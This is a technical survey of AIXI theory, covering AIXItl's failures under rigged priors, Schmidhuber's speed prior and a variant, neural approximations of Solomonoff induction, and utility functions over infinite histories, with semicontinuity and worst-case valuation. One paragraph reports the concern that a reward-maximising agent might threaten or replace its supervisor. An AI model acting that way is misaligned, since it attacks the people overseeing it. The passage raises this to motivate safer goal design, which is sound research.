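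Together, the two programs keep the agent from pressing. In cycle 8, the first program would press for 7/8, but the second claims 8/9 for a press in cycle 9. In cycle 9, the first program claims 15/16 for a press in cycle 16. No cycle after the first is a power of both two and three, so whenever one program would press, the other claims more for waiting. Adding more programs doesn't help, since a program that presses now can't claim more than the current payoff. The agent keeps waiting for as long as the two programs can compute their claims within t steps.

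### The Gödel prior

AIXItl also depends on which universal machine defines its prior. Leike constructed a universal prior, the Gödel prior, under which AIXItl takes no action. It is named after Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable.

One can produce a similar effect by adding a routine to an ordinary universal machine. The routine first checks all proofs of l_P bits to find the programs that AIXItl would admit. In each cycle, it runs these programs on the history for t steps. If any of them claims more than 0, it sets all rewards from that cycle onwards to 0. (The routine has to search for proofs about the machine that contains it, but a standard theorem of computability allows this.)

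No admitted program ever outputs a reward estimate above 0, provided the formal system proves only true statements. If one did, the routine would make the program's true value 0, so the estimate would be too high. But the system has proved that the program never overestimates its value. AIXItl therefore has no basis for choosing one action over another, and a version that acts only on positive estimates would do nothing.

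But no claim ever triggers the routine, so it never changes a reward. The altered machine therefore gives every history the same probability as the original, and the uncapped AIXI behaves as before. AIXItl fails only because it can't prove anything useful about the prior. Its optimality theorem still holds, since none of its competitors can claim more than 0 either. This shows that the theorem guarantees little by itself, but AIXItl wouldn't necessarily fail on an ordinary machine, because the routine is designed to defeat one particular set of limits.

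Other priors mislead AIXI even without a time limit. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow almost any chosen computable policy. This prior assigns a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The agent never learns that deviating would not have this effect, because it would have to deviate to find out. It keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from doing so.

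Simulating the original machine on the rigged one takes only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 10 bits for ε = 0.001. A predictor such as Solomonoff's can recover from a bad prior because it keeps receiving data whatever it predicts, but an agent may never take the action that would correct its mistake.

### Schmidhuber's speed prior

In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a different way to make the universal prior computable. His speed prior gives a program less weight the longer it takes to print the data, without setting a fixed time limit.

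The method runs programs in phases. In phase i, every program of length n ≤ i bits runs for 2^(i−n) steps, so a program's running time doubles with each new phase and halves with each extra bit of length. The speed prior of x is the probability that a randomly chosen program prints x in its allotted time, where phase i has probability 2^-i and coin flips then determine the program.

On the toy machine, B needs 30 steps to print 010 and first gets enough time in phase 7, when it is allowed 32. C needs 60 steps and first gets enough time in phase 9, when it is allowed 64. B succeeds in phase 7 and every later phase, so it contributes 1/4 × (2^-7 + 2^-8 + …) = 1/256. C contributes 1/8 × (2^-9 + 2^-10 + …) = 1/2048. After the data 010, B therefore has 8/9 of the total weight, compared with 2/3 under the universal prior.

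Unlike the plain cut-off, this method shows how far the estimate could still be from its limit. After k phases, all the remaining phases together have probability 2^-k, so they can't add more than that. The bounds on the speed prior of 010 close in on 9/2048, or about 0.00439:

| Phases completed | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.00195 | 0.00977 |
| 8 | 0.00293 | 0.00684 |
| 9 | 0.00366 | 0.00562 |
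| 10 | 0.00403 | 0.00500 |
| 12 | 0.00430 | 0.00455 |

A program that has printed nothing so far may still print 010 in a million steps, but its contribution would then be tiny, which makes the speed prior computable.

### A variant with prediction bounds

Schmidhuber's prior had few proven guarantees for prediction until Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied it alongside a variant of their own. They showed that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior gives a program of n bits that prints x in t steps the weight 2^(-2n)/t. Their variant uses

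2^-n/t

and adds up these weights over all programs that print x. So doubling the running time costs a program as much as one extra bit of length. For 010 on the toy machine, B's weight is (1/4)/30 = 1/120 and C's is (1/8)/60 = 1/480, which gives B 4/5 of the total.

Both priors favour data that some program can produce quickly. In the variant, the strings that take more than t steps to compute have a combined probability of at most 1/t. If one program prints a sequence quickly, programs that grow ever slower relative to it eventually have almost no influence on the predictions.

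Filan and colleagues proved that the variant learns sequences from any source whose probabilities a program can estimate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. If an ideal predictor that knows the source has an expected loss of L over the first n symbols, the variant's expected loss exceeds L by at most

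2D + 2√(L·D), where D grows no faster than log n.

If each error counts as a loss of 1, the ideal predictor makes no errors on a deterministic sequence, so L = 0 and the variant makes at most about log n errors. For random sequences, L may grow in proportion to n, and the variant's excess loss over L is at most of order √(n log n), which still becomes negligible per symbol as n grows.

Schmidhuber's prior also makes at most about log n errors on a deterministic sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time. In 2016 it was still unknown whether the prior can learn stochastic sequences, which come from a random source. For n fair coin flips, a program that prints one particular outcome usually needs about n bits, so the variant gives it a weight of about 2^-n, reduced by its running time. This is close to the outcome's true probability. Schmidhuber's prior gives the outcome a weight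 of about 2^(-2n), which adds a term proportional to n to the error bound. The bound then allows a fixed fraction of errors forever, so it guarantees almost nothing. Filan and colleagues suspected that the stronger result was false for Schmidhuber's prior, but did not prove it.

The variant has a better guarantee but is much slower to compute. After k phases, the programs not yet counted could add as much as 2/(k + 1) to the variant, but at most 2^-k to Schmidhuber's prior. The difference comes from long programs that run quickly. There may be 2^(k+1) programs of k + 1 bits, and each may need just k + 1 steps. Their weights in the variant then add up to 1/(k + 1).

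Ten phases, or about 18,000 steps, are enough to guarantee an error below 0.001 for Schmidhuber's prior. The same argument requires 1,999 phases, or more than 10^600 steps, for the variant.

| | Schmidhuber's prior | Variant by Filan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of an n-bit program that takes t steps | 2^(-2n)/t, up to a constant factor | 2^-n/t |
| Errors on deterministic polynomial-time sequences | About log n at most | About log n at most |
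| Extra loss on stochastic polynomial-time sequences | No useful bound known in 2016 | Order √(n log n) at most |
| Time to approximate for any string | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time along a polynomial-time sequence | Polynomial | Exponential |

Neither prior has a polynomial-time approximation that works for all strings. By Putnam's diagonal argument, such an approximation would mispredict every symbol of some sequence computable in polynomial time, even though it should make at most about log n errors on such a sequence.

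### A fixed limit or a gradual penalty

Hutter's example of an encrypted message shows how the methods differ. A short program can decrypt the message by finding the prime factors of the public key, but it may run for an astronomically long time. The universal prior gives this program a high weight because it is short, while a plain cut-off gives it no weight if it needs more than T steps. A speed prior reduces its weight without excluding it. In the variant, a program that takes 2^60 steps has the same weight as a one-step program that is 60 bits longer.

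A plain cut-off also fails on long sequences. Printing a symbol takes at least one step, so no program can print more than T symbols in T steps. Once the sequence has T symbols, the estimate is 0 for every continuation and the method can't make a prediction. The designer has to raise T as the data accumulate.

One solution is to let the limit grow with the length of the data. In 1989 Vladimir Vovk showed that a polynomial-time predictor can learn every source that stays within a polynomial time limit chosen in advance, provided that the source has a short enough description. But a limit of n² steps may exclude a source that needs n³. Filan and colleagues say their variant has the advantage of covering all polynomials at once, but it is far too slow to use. If the designer has good reason to expect a particular time limit, Vovk's method seems the better choice.

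### Neural networks trained on time-limited programs

More recent work avoids running all the programs for every prediction. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, ran random programs in advance and trained neural networks to predict their outputs. To predict these outputs well, a network has to estimate which kinds of program could have produced the symbols so far.

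"Learning Universal Predictors" used the plain cut-off, with a third limit on the length of the output. Its universal machine had seven instructions and 200 memory cells, and each program ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols. The paper also proved that the random programs needn't come from fair coin flips. Under mild conditions, another computable way of choosing them still gives a universal prior, which corresponds to a different universal machine. In the paper's experiments, a better way of choosing programs produced 137 times as many interesting ones.

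Larger networks generally predicted better. All of them beat a baseline computed from shortened versions of the programs that had generated the data. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe this baseline as a loose upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff's method, so beating it doesn't show that the networks matched that method. Transformers, the type of network used in most language models, also gained a little accuracy on other tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But Transformers trained directly on those tasks failed to generalise from 256 symbols to 1,024.

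The training procedure must also handle programs that print fewer than 256 symbols. Grau-Moya and colleagues ignored the network's predictions after the end of each output, so the network learned only which symbol comes next when there is one. This has the same effect as rescaling the prior's probabilities to add up to 1. Padding short outputs with a special end symbol would preserve the missing probability, but they note that this requires distinguishing programs that have halted from programs that loop without printing.

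*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews this line of work. In theory, the best network for this kind of training makes the same predictions as a Bayesian mixture of the sources of its training data, provided that the network is large enough to represent the mixture and training finds the right solution. Genewein and colleagues cite tests by Falck and others in which leading language models systematically violated a condition that Bayesian predictors must satisfy, and attribute this to the gap between real networks and the ideal.

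Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much harm such a gap can do. Let η be the network's total excess loss in bits, averaged over the mixture of environments. In an environment with prior weight w, its total squared prediction error is at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The first term is the usual loss during learning, and the second comes from the approximation. For w = 2^-20 and η = 0.01, the first term in the brackets is 20 and the second is over 10,000. A network that is almost perfect on average can therefore still do terribly in a rare environment.

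Their proof that such failures can occur uses a string that is very unlikely under the mixture but certain in one environment. Suppose the string has probability 2^-20 and the approximation replaces the 10,485 predictions after it with coin flips. This adds less than 0.01 bits to the average loss, because the string almost never occurs. But in the environment where it is certain, the total squared error rises by more than 5,200. When Li and Teng average the error over all environments, weighting each by its prior, the approximation adds only an amount proportional to η.

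Training can also speed up a search through programs. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* gives the time for a universal search as 2^ℓ × T, where T is the running time of the solution and ℓ is its length in bits under the encoding that guides the search. The logarithm of this is ℓ + log₂ T, the same trade-off between length and time as in the variant speed prior. Training can reduce ℓ by giving common pieces of code shorter encodings, and each bit saved halves the search time.

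### The value of what a program has not printed

Under a speed prior, even programs that never stop printing lose weight as the history grows. In the toy example, the variant gives 010 a total weight of 1/96 and 0101 a weight of 1/160. The missing 1/240 is semimeasure loss, and half of it comes from B, which never stops printing. B's weight falls only because it takes 30 steps to print three symbols and 40 to print four.

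Printing n symbols takes at least n steps, so the variant's weights for all strings of length n add up to at most 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows. A speed prior therefore has the same problem as a plain cut-off, except that it loses probability gradually. In the limit, it leaves none for infinite histories.

A predictor can again rescale the probabilities, but an agent that adds up expected utilities must assign a utility to the missing probability, and a computable prior doesn't supply one. Counting unprinted rewards as 0, as AIXItl's simplest programs do, gives a lower bound only if rewards can't be negative. If losses are possible, a program that stops before printing a loss of 100 makes the future look better than it is.

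## 2012 to 2015: valuing an unfinished history at its worst continuation

Goals that allow for losses need a more general rule than counting unprinted rewards as 0. The rule must derive the value of an unfinished history from the values of complete ones. In 2012 Anja Heinisch and Alex Mennen each described an AIXI-style agent whose goal is defined over complete histories. A later proposal, made no later than early 2015, added the rule that an unfinished history has the value of its worst possible continuation.

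### From rewards to utilities

AIXI receives its rewards as part of its percepts and will use any available means to make them large. If a supervisor gives the rewards, AIXI may do what the supervisor wants, but it may also threaten the supervisor or replace them with someone more compliant. Heinisch therefore removed the reward from the percept. Her agent has a utility function U, fixed in advance, that assigns a number to every history up to the horizon. It chooses the actions with the highest expected U under the universal prior. AIXI is the special case in which U adds up the rewards recorded in the history. Heinisch thought her approach was safer but harder, because the designer has to specify beforehand which histories are good.

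Mennen objected that such a utility still depends only on what the agent sees. Suppose two environment programs return the same percepts, but in one a fire is burning in a room that the agent never enters. Any function of the history assigns both programs the same utility. Mennen's utility therefore takes the environment program q and the agent's actions as inputs, since together they determine everything that happens, including what the agent doesn't see.

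Heinisch showed that the two kinds of utility lead to the same choices. Suppose a history is consistent with two programs, q1 with weight 1/4 and q2 with weight 1/8, and Mennen's utility is 1 in q1 and 0.4 in q2. The history then contributes 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.4 = 0.3 to the expected utility. A function of histories contributes the same amount if it assigns this history the weighted average of the two utilities, 0.3 / (3/8) = 0.8. So for every agent of Mennen's type, there is one of Heinisch's type that acts identically.

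The drawback of this conversion is that taking the average requires dividing by the total weight of all programs that fit the history. The average is therefore in general only limit computable, like the universal prior's predictions, even if the utility for each program is lower semicomputable. Heinisch tentatively favoured Mennen's version for this reason.

### Removing the horizon

Heinisch kept a finite horizon that moves with the agent, but called it a very problematic assumption. Mennen let the agent live forever. There are then infinitely many policies to compare and possibly no best one, so his agent compares actions by the supremum of what they can lead to. (The supremum of a set of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. The infimum is the largest number that none of them falls below.)

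Mennen noticed that this agent can fail completely, in an example with the same payoffs as the button problem. In every cycle, the supremum after waiting is 1 and pressing is worth less than that, so the agent never presses.

One remedy is to settle for a nearly optimal policy. In its first cycle, the agent picks a small tolerance ε, chooses any policy whose value is within ε of the supremum, and follows it forever. With ε = 0.001, a policy that presses in cycle 1,000 qualifies. The agent must choose only once. If it chose again in cycle 1,000, it could postpone pressing to cycle 2,000, which is also within the tolerance, and then to cycle 4,000.

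Mennen's main remedy was to assume that the utility function is continuous, meaning that as action sequences agree with a given sequence for more and more steps from the start, their utilities approach that sequence's utility. He proved that if the utility function is also bounded, the agent achieves the supremum, so a best policy exists and the agent follows one.

The condition doesn't require the agent to discount individual rewards, a practice Heinisch disliked and Mennen grudgingly accepted. Heinisch doubted that an algorithm could work with infinite histories at all, because there are uncountably many and no algorithm can read even one to its end. Mennen replied that an algorithm computing the utility can read the sequence of actions as it arrives and stop once it has reached the desired precision. He thought this was equivalent to his continuity condition.

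*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) makes this precise. It defines a utility as computable if two algorithms can read the beginning of a history and return a lower and an upper bound on its utility, and both bounds converge to the true value as the algorithms read more. No such pair exists for the button problem. After any number of cycles without a press, a press worth nearly 1 is still possible, so the upper bound can't fall below 1 even for the history in which the agent never presses, which has a utility of 0.

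De Blanc also showed why Mennen needed the utility to be bounded. Suppose a history is worth t if a light first turns on in cycle t, and 0 if it stays off. If a 100-bit program turns the light on after 10^100 cycles, its weight is only 2^-100, but it adds about 10^70 to the expected utility. Slightly longer programs can describe vastly longer waits, and the waits grow faster than the weights shrink, so the expected utility of every policy is infinite. De Blanc proved that the expected utility is infinite or undefined whenever an algorithm can find, for any amount of utility, a beginning of a history that guarantees at least that much.

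### The worst-case rule

The rule for unfinished histories came out of a discussion of Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that we can't assign definite probabilities to. A common way to handle it is to calculate each option's expected utility under every probability we can't rule out, then choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

Suppose we know only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 on heads. Its worst-case expected profit is 0.4 × 110 − 50 = −6 cents, so the rule rejects it. The rule also rejects the matching bet on tails for the same reason, but it accepts both bets together because they guarantee a profit of 10 cents.

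The proposal for the worst-case rule suggested that an AIXI-style agent faces this kind of uncertainty because its computing power is limited. The universal prior supplies ordinary probabilities for everything else. But the agent may only be able to prove that its expected utility lies between two numbers a and b, which usually differ because of the halting problem. A natural approximation is to cap the running time of every program, but the agent must then assign a value to the histories left unfinished.

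For a finite history x, the rule is

U(x) = inf U(xy),

where y ranges over all infinite continuations and xy is x followed by y. The value of x is therefore the highest guarantee that x provides, whatever comes next.

This value is easy to calculate for an agent with discounted rewards. If each reward lies between −1 and 1 and the reward at cycle t has weight 0.9^t, the weights remaining after n cycles add up to 9 × 0.9^n. The worst continuation gives −1 in every cycle, so the rule subtracts this amount from the discounted total so far. If the total after 10 cycles is 2, the rule values the history at about 2 − 3.14 = −1.14. After 100 cycles, it would subtract only about 0.0002.

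If rewards can't be negative, the worst continuation adds no reward, so the rule gives the same value as counting unprinted rewards as 0. The rule also gives a lower bound when negative rewards are possible.

The original suggestion combined the worst-case assumption with a discount, in the hope of avoiding endless delay. When asked to explain, its author said that avoiding endless delay calls for an upper semicontinuous U, which is half of Mennen's continuity condition. Taking the infimum is a separate step that extends such a U to finite histories.

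### Objections to assuming the worst

One objection is that the rule ignores how unlikely the worst continuation is. For any unfinished history, some program prints that history and then continues it with terrible outcomes. That program needs many extra bits, so it would have a tiny weight under the universal prior, but the infimum gives it full weight. If one action leads to an unfinished history that will almost certainly be worth 0.9 but could conceivably be worth 0, and another leads to one that is worth 0.1 however it continues, the rule picks the second.

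Using the worst case is defensible when longer runs narrow the gap between the worst and the likely continuations, because the agent can't calculate the missing probabilities and a guarantee remains valid even if the agent's guesses are wrong. But for some utilities the gap never narrows. Suppose a history is worth 1 if a certain disaster never happens and 0 if it does. If the disaster remains possible after any finite history, every unfinished history without a disaster has a worst-case value of 0, the same as a history with one. An agent that stops all its programs early then has no reason to avoid the disaster. With discounting, the values would still differ, because a later disaster would reduce a history's value by less.

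The infimum also covers the agent's own future actions, because a history records actions as well as percepts. In the button problem, the worst continuation of 1,000 cycles of waiting is that the agent never presses, so this history has value 0 even if the agent's policy is to press in the next cycle. A less pessimistic version could fix the policy and take the infimum only over the percepts.

Nate Soares, whose discussion included the proposal, later rejected the general practice of maximising the lowest expected utility. *Knightian uncertainty* illustrates the problem using two boxes, each with drawers A and B. You must choose a drawer without knowing which box you face.

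| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,300 (expected: $3) | Gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,500 (expected: $5) | Gain $10 |

The lowest expected result is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B, so the rule chooses A and almost certainly loses $1,000, even though drawer B couldn't have lost anything. This happens because the rule assumes the worst about which box it is but averages over the contents.

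Similarly, an agent that uses worst-case values for unfinished histories assumes the worst about what a program hasn't printed yet, but averages as usual over which program is the true one. So it may well accept a 99% chance of a terrible outcome if the remaining 1% is good enough.

Another objection to maximising the lowest expected utility is that it makes people abandon their plans. Suppose a second, fair coin decides whether the bet on offer is the one on heads or the one on tails of the coin with the unknown bias. Before the fair coin lands, agreeing to take whichever bet comes up has an expected profit of 5 cents, whatever the bias of the first coin. Once it has landed, only one bet is left, and someone who follows the rule would reject it, so they would prefer not to see the fair coin.

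This doesn't carry over to the worst-case rule as long as the running-time limit stays the same. The rule gives each unfinished history one fixed number, and the agent takes an ordinary average of these numbers. A plan that is best at the start therefore remains best later.

### Upper and lower semicontinuity

The first n cycles of an infinite history h have a worst-case value, the infimum of U over all their infinite continuations, and a best-case value, the supremum over the same continuations. As n grows, fewer continuations remain possible, so the worst-case value never falls and the best-case value never rises. U(h) lies between them because h is one of the continuations.

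U is lower semicontinuous at h if the worst-case value rises to U(h), upper semicontinuous at h if the best-case value falls to U(h), and continuous at h if both hold.

For the button problem, the limits are as follows:

| History | Utility | Limit of worst-case values | Limit of best-case values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First press at cycle 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First press at cycle 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
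| Never pressed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Once the agent has pressed, nothing can change the utility, so the worst-case and best-case values both equal it from then on. If the agent never presses, the worst-case value is 0 from the start, which is the correct utility, but the best-case value stays at 1. The utility is therefore lower semicontinuous everywhere, and upper semicontinuous everywhere except at the history in which the agent never presses.

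*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, an essay from early 2015, makes the same diagnosis for a simpler button, which is worth 1 no matter when the agent presses it and 0 if it never does. Here a best policy does exist, since the agent can press in cycle 1. But in each cycle the agent can still get 1 by pressing later, so it has no reason to press now and may never press. The essay attributes the paradox to the utility function rather than to the agent's reasoning, and proposes allowing only upper semicontinuous utility functions.

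This condition restricts the goals a designer can give the agent. In the original button problem, the value of never pressing must be at least the limit of the values of later and later presses. A designer can satisfy this by making late presses lose value, as discounting does, or by raising the value of never pressing from 0 to 1. In the second case the agent may still wait forever, but it loses no utility by doing so. The condition rules out the goal in the original example, where every late press is worth nearly 1 and never pressing is worth 0. Whether that is a loss depends on whether anyone could reasonably have such a goal, a question other researchers later disputed.

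All computable utilities pass the test because they are continuous. To calculate U(h) to within 0.1, an algorithm reads only finitely many cycles of h, so it returns the same answer for every history that begins with those cycles. A designer who requires computable utilities therefore excludes the button problem, perhaps without noticing.

The condition also means the agent doesn't have to answer some questions that no algorithm can answer. Suppose the agent can give up 0.01 in utility to start a search for a fast method of solving some class of problems, and no one knows whether such a method exists. Whether the search ever succeeds is a question about halting. But if U is upper semicontinuous, a very late success can't be worth much more than no success. If success at cycle t is worth 1/t more than failure, for example, a success after cycle 100 is worth less than the 0.01 the agent gave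 up, so the agent only needs to know whether the search will succeed before then.

*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* argues that an agent with a steeply discounted utility need not ignore the distant future if it values every universe in Solomonoff's mixture at once. If a program prints a universe, a slightly longer program can run it, skip the first n cycles and print the rest, so that cycle n of the first universe is the beginning of the second. The extra length is about K(n) bits, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. Whatever happens at cycle n therefore counts at least about 2^(−K(n)) times as much as it would at the start.

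For n = 1,000,000, K(n) is around 20 bits, so this factor is about one in a million, while the discount factor 0.9^1,000,000 is about 10^(−45,758). Hutter also favoured the slower-declining weights for AIXI. In the discussion of the essay, a critic doubted that a moment in the far future deserves extra care just because its number has a short description. AIXI itself gets no such benefit, because it discards every program that contradicts its history, including nearly all the shifted ones.

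### Why a best policy exists

The essay doesn't prove that upper semicontinuity removes the paradox, but the basic result has a short proof. Suppose that the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts, that U is bounded and upper semicontinuous, and, for now, that the agent's prior loses no probability. Then some policy has the highest expected utility.

The proof depends on the space of histories being compact. This means that any infinite list of histories has an infinite sublist whose members agree with a single history for more and more cycles. The space of policies is also compact, because a policy picks one of finitely many actions at each of countably many finite histories. For instance, with two actions and two percepts, an agent making its first three choices could face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different situations, so there are 2^7 = 128 possible plans for the first three cycles.

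1. For a policy π, let V(π) be its expected utility, and let V_n(π) be the expected best-case value after n cycles. V_n(π) depends only on π's plan for the first n cycles. It can only fall as n grows, and it never falls below V(π).
2. Let v be the supremum of V over all policies. Call a plan for n cycles promising if its V_n is at least v. For every n, there is a promising plan. One of the finitely many plans has the highest V_n, and if even that were less than v, every policy's expected utility would be capped below v, so v couldn't be the supremum.
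3. If we cut the last cycle off a promising plan, the shorter plan is promising too, since V_n is never lower for smaller n. The promising plans therefore form a tree that has finitely many branches at each point and contains plans of every length.
4. Such a tree has a path that never ends. To find it, always move to an extension that itself has promising extensions of every length. One must exist, because otherwise the finitely many options would all run out at some point. The path defines a complete policy π*, and V_n(π*) is at least v for every n.
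5. Since U is upper semicontinuous, the best-case value falls to U(h) along every history h. Since U is also bounded, the expected values follow, and V_n(π*) falls to V(π*). So V(π*) is at least v, and no policy is better than π*.

Only the last step needs upper semicontinuity, and that step fails in the button problem. There v is 1 and any plan that includes a press is worth less than 1, so the only promising plan for n cycles is to wait throughout. The endless path is therefore the policy of never pressing, which has V_n = 1 for every n but an expected utility of 0.

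The same argument shows that Mennen's agent needs only half of his continuity condition. In each cycle, the agent takes an action that keeps the supremum as high as it was. After n cycles, the best expected utility still available is therefore v on average. The expected best-case value can't be lower, so V_n is at least v for every n, and step 5 applies again. The agent may break ties in any way. It may even put something off forever, but only if this doesn't lower its expected utility.

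Upper semicontinuity is sufficient for a best policy to exist but not necessary, since the button that is always worth 1 has a best policy without upper semicontinuity. Vanessa Kosoy, who probably wrote the proposal for unfinished histories, later made the similar remark that a decision rule usually needs to be at least upper semicontinuous for an optimal policy to exist.

### What the worst-case rule adds

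Solomonoff's prior loses probability because some programs stop printing. We can cover this case by treating a finite history as one that continues with blanks forever. The finite histories then belong to the same compact space as the infinite ones, and the same proof works if U is upper semicontinuous on the whole space.

Under the worst-case rule, if the best-case values fell to U(h) for an infinite history h before unfinished histories were included, they still do afterward. Suppose an unfinished history x agrees with h for the first n cycles. By the rule, U(x) is no higher than the utility of any infinite continuation of x. These continuations also agree with h for n cycles, so the best-case value after n cycles already included them, and including x can't raise it.

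The rule can't make a utility upper semicontinuous if it wasn't already, because it changes neither the best-case values nor the values of infinite histories. In the button problem, the rule assigns 0 to every unfinished history without a press. Never pressing is still worth 0, pressing at cycle 1,000 is still worth 0.999, and the best-case value after any amount of waiting is still 1.

Suppose the agent knows that it faces the button, and the button's program never stops printing. With the uncapped prior, the agent then never has to value an unfinished history, so the worst-case rule never applies and the agent delays exactly as it did without the rule. The requirement that U be upper semicontinuous is what prevents endless delay.

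By the argument above, any value no higher than the best-case value of the unfinished history satisfies that requirement on finite histories, so the infimum is only one option. The researcher who proposed the rule recognised that other extensions were possible, and on reflection found the infimum unattractive. If a program stops because the universe ends, the rule treats this as just as bad as the universe turning into hell, though intuitively the universe ending is better.

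With discounted rewards, we can respect this intuition: if a universe ends, we value it at its total reward so far. In the example with a total of 2 after 10 cycles, a value of 2 is allowed because it lies between the worst-case value of −1.14 and the best-case value of 5.14.

But a designer can't assign every ending a value of 0. Consider a history that is hell from the first cycle, with a reward of −1 in every cycle and a discounted total of −9. If the universe could end after any number of these cycles for a value of 0, finite histories could agree with this one for longer and longer but always be worth 9 more, and the utility would not be upper semicontinuous at that history. So a universe that ends after a very long time in hell has to be worth almost as little as one in which hell never ends.

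### A bonus for living forever

The reverse of the button problem is a utility that is upper but not lower semicontinuous. Suppose that a life of T years is worth 1 − e^(−T/τ), where τ is a fixed number of years, and that an endless life is worth 2. However long a finite life lasts, its value stays below 1, so living forever brings a bonus of 1 on top of what any finite life could approach. With τ = 10, the values are:

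| Years survived so far | Worst-case value | Best-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.632 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 2 |
| Limit | 1 | 2 |

From the start, the best-case value equals the utility of an endless life, so this utility function is upper semicontinuous. A best policy exists, and an agent that seeks endless life has no reason to delay actions that would help it achieve that. But the worst-case value never rises above 1, because the agent could die in the next year however long it has survived.

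This can reverse the agent's choices. Suppose a treatment gives a 60% chance of endless life and a 40% chance of immediate death, while refusing it guarantees a life of exactly 100 years. The treatment has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and refusing is worth slightly less than 1. Now suppose the agent follows each possibility for only n years and assumes the worst case after that. At n = 50, the treatment scores 0.6 × 0.993 = 0.596 and refusing scores 0.993. At n = 1,000, the scores are about 0.6 and 1. Refusing scores higher for every n, so more computing time never leads the agent to the better choice.

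The utility that depends on whether a disaster ever happens has the same defect. Avoiding the disaster forever is worth 1, but the worst-case value of every finite history is 0. Worst-case values approach the true utility along every history only if U is lower semicontinuous, while the proof that a best policy exists requires U to be upper semicontinuous. Every computable utility meets both conditions, including discounted sums of bounded rewards.

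## 2015 and 2016: how computable AIXI's values are, and termination read as death

With discounted, bounded rewards, a best policy always exists, but the agent still has to find it. In 2015, Leike and Hutter worked out how close an algorithm can come to finding it. The answer depends on which of two definitions of AIXI's value we use, because they treat histories that end early differently.

### Two definitions of value

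Let γ(k) be the weight of the reward r_k in cycle k, with all the weights adding up to 1. Let ν(h) be the probability that the environment ν returns the percepts in the history h when the agent takes the actions in h. The iterative value of a policy is

W = the limit, as m goes to infinity, of the sum of ν(h) × (γ(1)r_1 + … + γ(m)r_m) over all histories h of m cycles.

The recursive value is

V = the sum over k = 1, 2, 3, … of γ(k) × (the sum of ν(h) × r_k over all histories h of k cycles).

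Both formulas include only histories that follow the policy. The iterative value counts rewards only from histories that reach cycle m, so if the percepts stop after cycle 5, the first five rewards are not counted once m is 6 or more. The recursive value weights each reward by the probability that the agent receives it, whatever happens afterward.

Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the agent chooses between two paths in its first cycle. The safe path gives a reward of 0.1 in every cycle and never ends. The risky path gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, but from the second cycle on, there is a chance of 1/2 each time that the environment ends before returning the next percept. The agent on the risky path therefore receives its kth reward with probability 2^-(k−1), and the recursive value is

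1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/4 + … = 2/3.

For the iterative value, we add up the weights of the first m cycles and multiply the total by the probability of reaching cycle m:

| Cycles counted | Risky, recursive | Risky, iterative | Safe, either definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.219 | 0.088 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.100 |
| Limit | 2/3 | 0 | 0.1 |

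The recursive agent takes the risky path and the iterative agent takes the safe one. In a starker example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment, while the other gives a tiny reward ε followed by zeros forever. The iterative agent takes ε, however small it is, so it doesn't maximise expected reward in an environment that can end.

They describe the iterative value as conditioning on surviving forever. This is a little misleading, because the formula never divides by the probability of survival. An agent that assumed it would survive would ignore the danger on the risky path, but the iterative agent gives up almost any reward to avoid that danger.

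Hutter used the iterative definition in his 2005 book on AIXI, and it follows naturally from the search methods of game-playing programs. The two definitions agree whenever the environment is certain to go on forever. They can differ for AIXI because, after every history, the probabilities its universal prior assigns to the next percept sum to less than one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) sets out both definitions and also finds that they differ only for semimeasures, such as this prior.

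### Levels of incomputability

Leike and Hutter argued that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary computer can approximate it and it can't guide practical research. To measure how far AIXI is from this standard, they used the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by how much more than an ordinary algorithm they require. Four of its levels matter here:

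- Δ1: an algorithm stops with the right answer.
- Δ2, or limit computable: an algorithm keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, but gives no sign that it has settled.
- Δ3: the same, if the algorithm can also consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells whether any given program halts.
- Δ4: the same, with a stronger oracle that also answers halting questions about machines that use the first one.

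These levels are upper bounds. For lower bounds, Leike and Hutter showed that an agent's actions can encode the answers to hard questions. A Σ1 question asks whether something ever happens, such as whether a program q ever prints a tenth symbol. A Π2 question asks whether something happens infinitely often, such as whether q keeps printing forever. A Σ3 question asks whether at least one of infinitely many Π2 questions has the answer yes, such as whether any program on an infinite list keeps printing forever. An agent whose actions encode the answers to every Σ1 question is Σ1-hard, so no algorithm can compute it. An agent whose actions encode the answers to every Π2 question isn't even limit computable.

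| Agent | Future | Optimal policy | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
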